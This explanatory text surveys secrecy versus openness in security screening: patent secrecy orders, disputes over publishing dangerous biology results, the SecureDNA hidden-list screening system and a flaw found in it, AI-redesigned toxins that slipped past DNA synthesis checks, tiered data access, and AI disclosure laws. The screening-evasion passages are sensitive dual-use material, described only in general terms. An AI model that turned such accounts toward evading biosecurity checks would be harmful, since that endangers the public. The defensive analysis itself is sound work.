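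Secrecy orders on inventions can last a long time because agencies renew most of them every year. In fiscal year 2017, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the government imposed 132 new orders and lifted 28, which brought the total to almost 5,800. Of the new orders, 39 applied to private inventors whose work was not even partly owned by the government. The public can see from these totals how often the government uses this power, but the totals don't reveal any of the inventions.

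According to an older report by the U.S. Congress, the patent office could do little about a mistaken secrecy order. It had to impose an order whenever an agency asked, and couldn't lift it until the agency agreed. If somebody had already published the invention, the office could only try to talk the agency out of the order. Such an order restricts the inventor even though the information is already public.

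### When scientists withhold a result

Supporters of publication argue that people can't challenge a rule or correct an entry they can't see, and that outside experts find mistakes the list's owner missed. Opponents reply that a hostile reader needs only one useful entry, and that nobody can withdraw a list after publishing it. Lewis and colleagues found that both openness and secrecy had gone wrong in biology.

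In 2013 researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently didn't neutralise. A journal agreed to let them withhold its genetic sequence until someone had developed a treatment. Withholding the sequence also kept most other laboratories from working on a treatment or assessing the danger. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about the sequence and the antitoxins.

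The opposite problem arose in 2011, after two research groups changed a bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. A US government advisory board recommended against publishing their papers, but one of the scientists had already presented his work at a conference. The dispute drew in governments and the World Health Organization. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late public argument over secrecy draws attention to the result and shows which methods experts consider most dangerous, much as the government's lawsuit did for *The Progressive*'s article.

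That dispute also shows why the two sides disagree. The same details that might have helped someone make a dangerous virus could also have told health officials which natural mutations to watch for. Lewis and colleagues conclude that no clear line separates information that can only do harm from everything else. They advise scientists to consider the risk before starting an experiment, and to disclose results in the way that gives defenders the greatest advantage over attackers. For example, a scientist can verify who receives the details, or publish a finding without pointing out how someone might misuse it.

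### Checking DNA orders against a hidden list

Companies that make DNA to order need to refuse orders for dangerous sequences, but a public list of everything they check for could show customers how to evade the check. Customers also want to keep their orders private, because a sequence may be a trade secret. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system that keeps both the list and the orders private.

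SecureDNA cuts each order into short pieces and looks for exact matches in a database of pieces from known hazards. It could hide the database by storing only scrambled versions of its entries. But the pieces are short, so an attacker could scramble every possible piece and compare the results. SecureDNA prevents this by scrambling the pieces with a secret key, k, which several independent computers called keyservers hold between them. The process has four steps:

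1. The DNA company converts a piece x into a scrambled value M(x) and raises it to a random power β, which only the company knows.
2. The keyservers raise the result to the power k and return it.
3. The company reverses the effect of β, which leaves M(x)ᵏ, and sends this value to the database.
4. The database holds M(d)ᵏ for each hazardous piece d, so it can report whether the two values match.

The keyservers can't recognise x because β disguises it, and the database can't work out x because it doesn't have the key k. No single keyserver has the whole key. In one arrangement, at least three of the five keyservers must work together to process a request.

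| Participant | What it can see |
|---|---|
| Customer | Their own order, and whether the company refuses it |
| DNA company | The order, and the result of the check |
| Keyservers | Disguised pieces that look random |
| Database server | The scrambled list, the size of the order and any matching entries |
| Curator | The hazards that the curator adds |

Approved laboratories can still obtain dangerous sequences for their research. A biosafety officer signs a digital token that lists the hazards a laboratory may work with, and the system ignores matches to those hazards.

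### What a denied order reveals

The cryptography hides the list but not the result of a check, because a company must know that an order is dangerous before it can refuse it. When Baum and colleagues described SecureDNA, every entry in its database came from a publicly known hazard. If the system denied an order, it also showed the company which hazard the order matched. Because the hazards were already public, a customer could learn something about how the check worked but little about which organisms were dangerous.

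Baum and colleagues hope eventually to let scientists add newly discovered threats that aren't yet public. If the system then denied an order that matched no public hazard, the customer could infer that someone had secretly marked the sequence as dangerous. Explaining the denial would disclose the entry, but explaining only the denials for public hazards would reveal which denials came from secret entries. Withholding all explanations would remove that difference, but honest customers wouldn't learn why their orders were denied, and a customer who knew the public hazards could still recognise an unexpected denial.

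The system's accuracy makes this worse. In a test on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that companies had made for customers, SecureDNA would have denied about 0.4 percent of the genes, and Baum and colleagues found no random false alarms. This accuracy benefits honest customers, but it also means that an unexpected denial is very unlikely to be a false alarm. As with a model's refusals, a denial can confirm only a candidate that the customer submitted.

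SecureDNA relies partly on limiting how many pieces a customer can check. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) reports a weakness in how the system's computers identified one another. Under some conditions, an attacker who controlled a corrupted server could have used this weakness to get around the limits. SecureDNA's developers fixed it in a new version.

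The outside researchers could find it because SecureDNA publishes most of its code. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, with the method public and only the key and the list secret. But the developers told Sherman and colleagues that they also rely on monitoring for suspicious behaviour, using code that the researchers hadn't seen, so nobody outside could test that part.

Sherman and colleagues also disagreed with the developers about how much the list's secrecy matters. The developers considered it less important because public documents already describe most known hazards, so secrecy mainly protects the few new ones. Sherman and colleagues thought it important and pointed out that a much simpler system would be enough if the list could be public. Other developers have chosen more openness. Paris Peace Forum's *Safeguarding gene synthesis* describes the Common Mechanism, a free screening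 program whose code anyone can inspect.

Any list may become less useful as AI systems learn to design sequences that don't resemble anything on it. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that screening against lists will miss more of these sequences over time, and recommends judging a sequence by what it does.

### Publishing a warning without the data

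In 2023 Microsoft scientists and the biochemist David Baker used AI to redesign a toxin's genetic code and sent the results to four DNA companies, whose checks missed nearly all of them, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT. A biosecurity official from the National Security Council who saw an early version of their paper advised them not to distribute it.

Researchers who found a weakness in screening software worked with others in the field to improve the software before publishing. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) appeared in *Science* two years later, after companies had begun using the improvements. The paper still drew attention to the weakness, but by then it was much harder to exploit.

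Anyone can read the paper, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which also developed the Common Mechanism, stores the sensitive data and software behind it and controls access in tiers. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says that the company gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently and that, as far as Microsoft knows, no leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement before.

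If IBBIS turns down an applicant because of who they are or what they plan to do, the refusal reveals nothing about the data. The tiers can still leak information, since anyone who sees that a file is in the most restricted tier knows that experts consider it especially dangerous. Broad tiers reveal less than narrow ones.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes five levels, with published definitions, for biological data that could be used to train AI models. The lowest level would cover the vast majority of data and carry no restrictions. Controls would become stricter at each higher level, and researchers using especially sensitive data would have to run their programs inside a secure facility without taking the data away. Scientists could use the definitions to predict which level applies. Hostile readers can also learn from them which kinds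 of data might be most useful, but only in general terms.

Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak, since sharing the data quickly would then help more people. They present their levels as preliminary. If AI models can learn dangerous abilities from ordinary sequence data alone, restricting the more detailed data won't prevent much harm.

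### What AI developers have to disclose

Laws for AI developers also separate what the public sees from what officials can see. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment.

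Developers may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Readers then know that something is missing and roughly what it is, so they can question the omission. Describing the missing detail is safer than publishing it, but a precise description could still direct a hostile reader to a weakness.

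The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar exception. Developers who sign the part on the most serious risks give the EU's AI Office their full safety frameworks. They publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks, but may leave out details that would make their safeguards less effective.

Neither set of rules requires developers to publish their filters' blocklists or training examples. A developer can therefore comply with both and still leave users unable to predict a particular refusal.

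The rules differ in who can check what a developer has removed. Under the European code, officials can compare the public summary with the full framework to see whether an omission protects the public or only spares the company embarrassment. California requires developers to keep the unredacted documents for five years but doesn't require them to file those documents with the state, so officials may see the missing passages only if they investigate.
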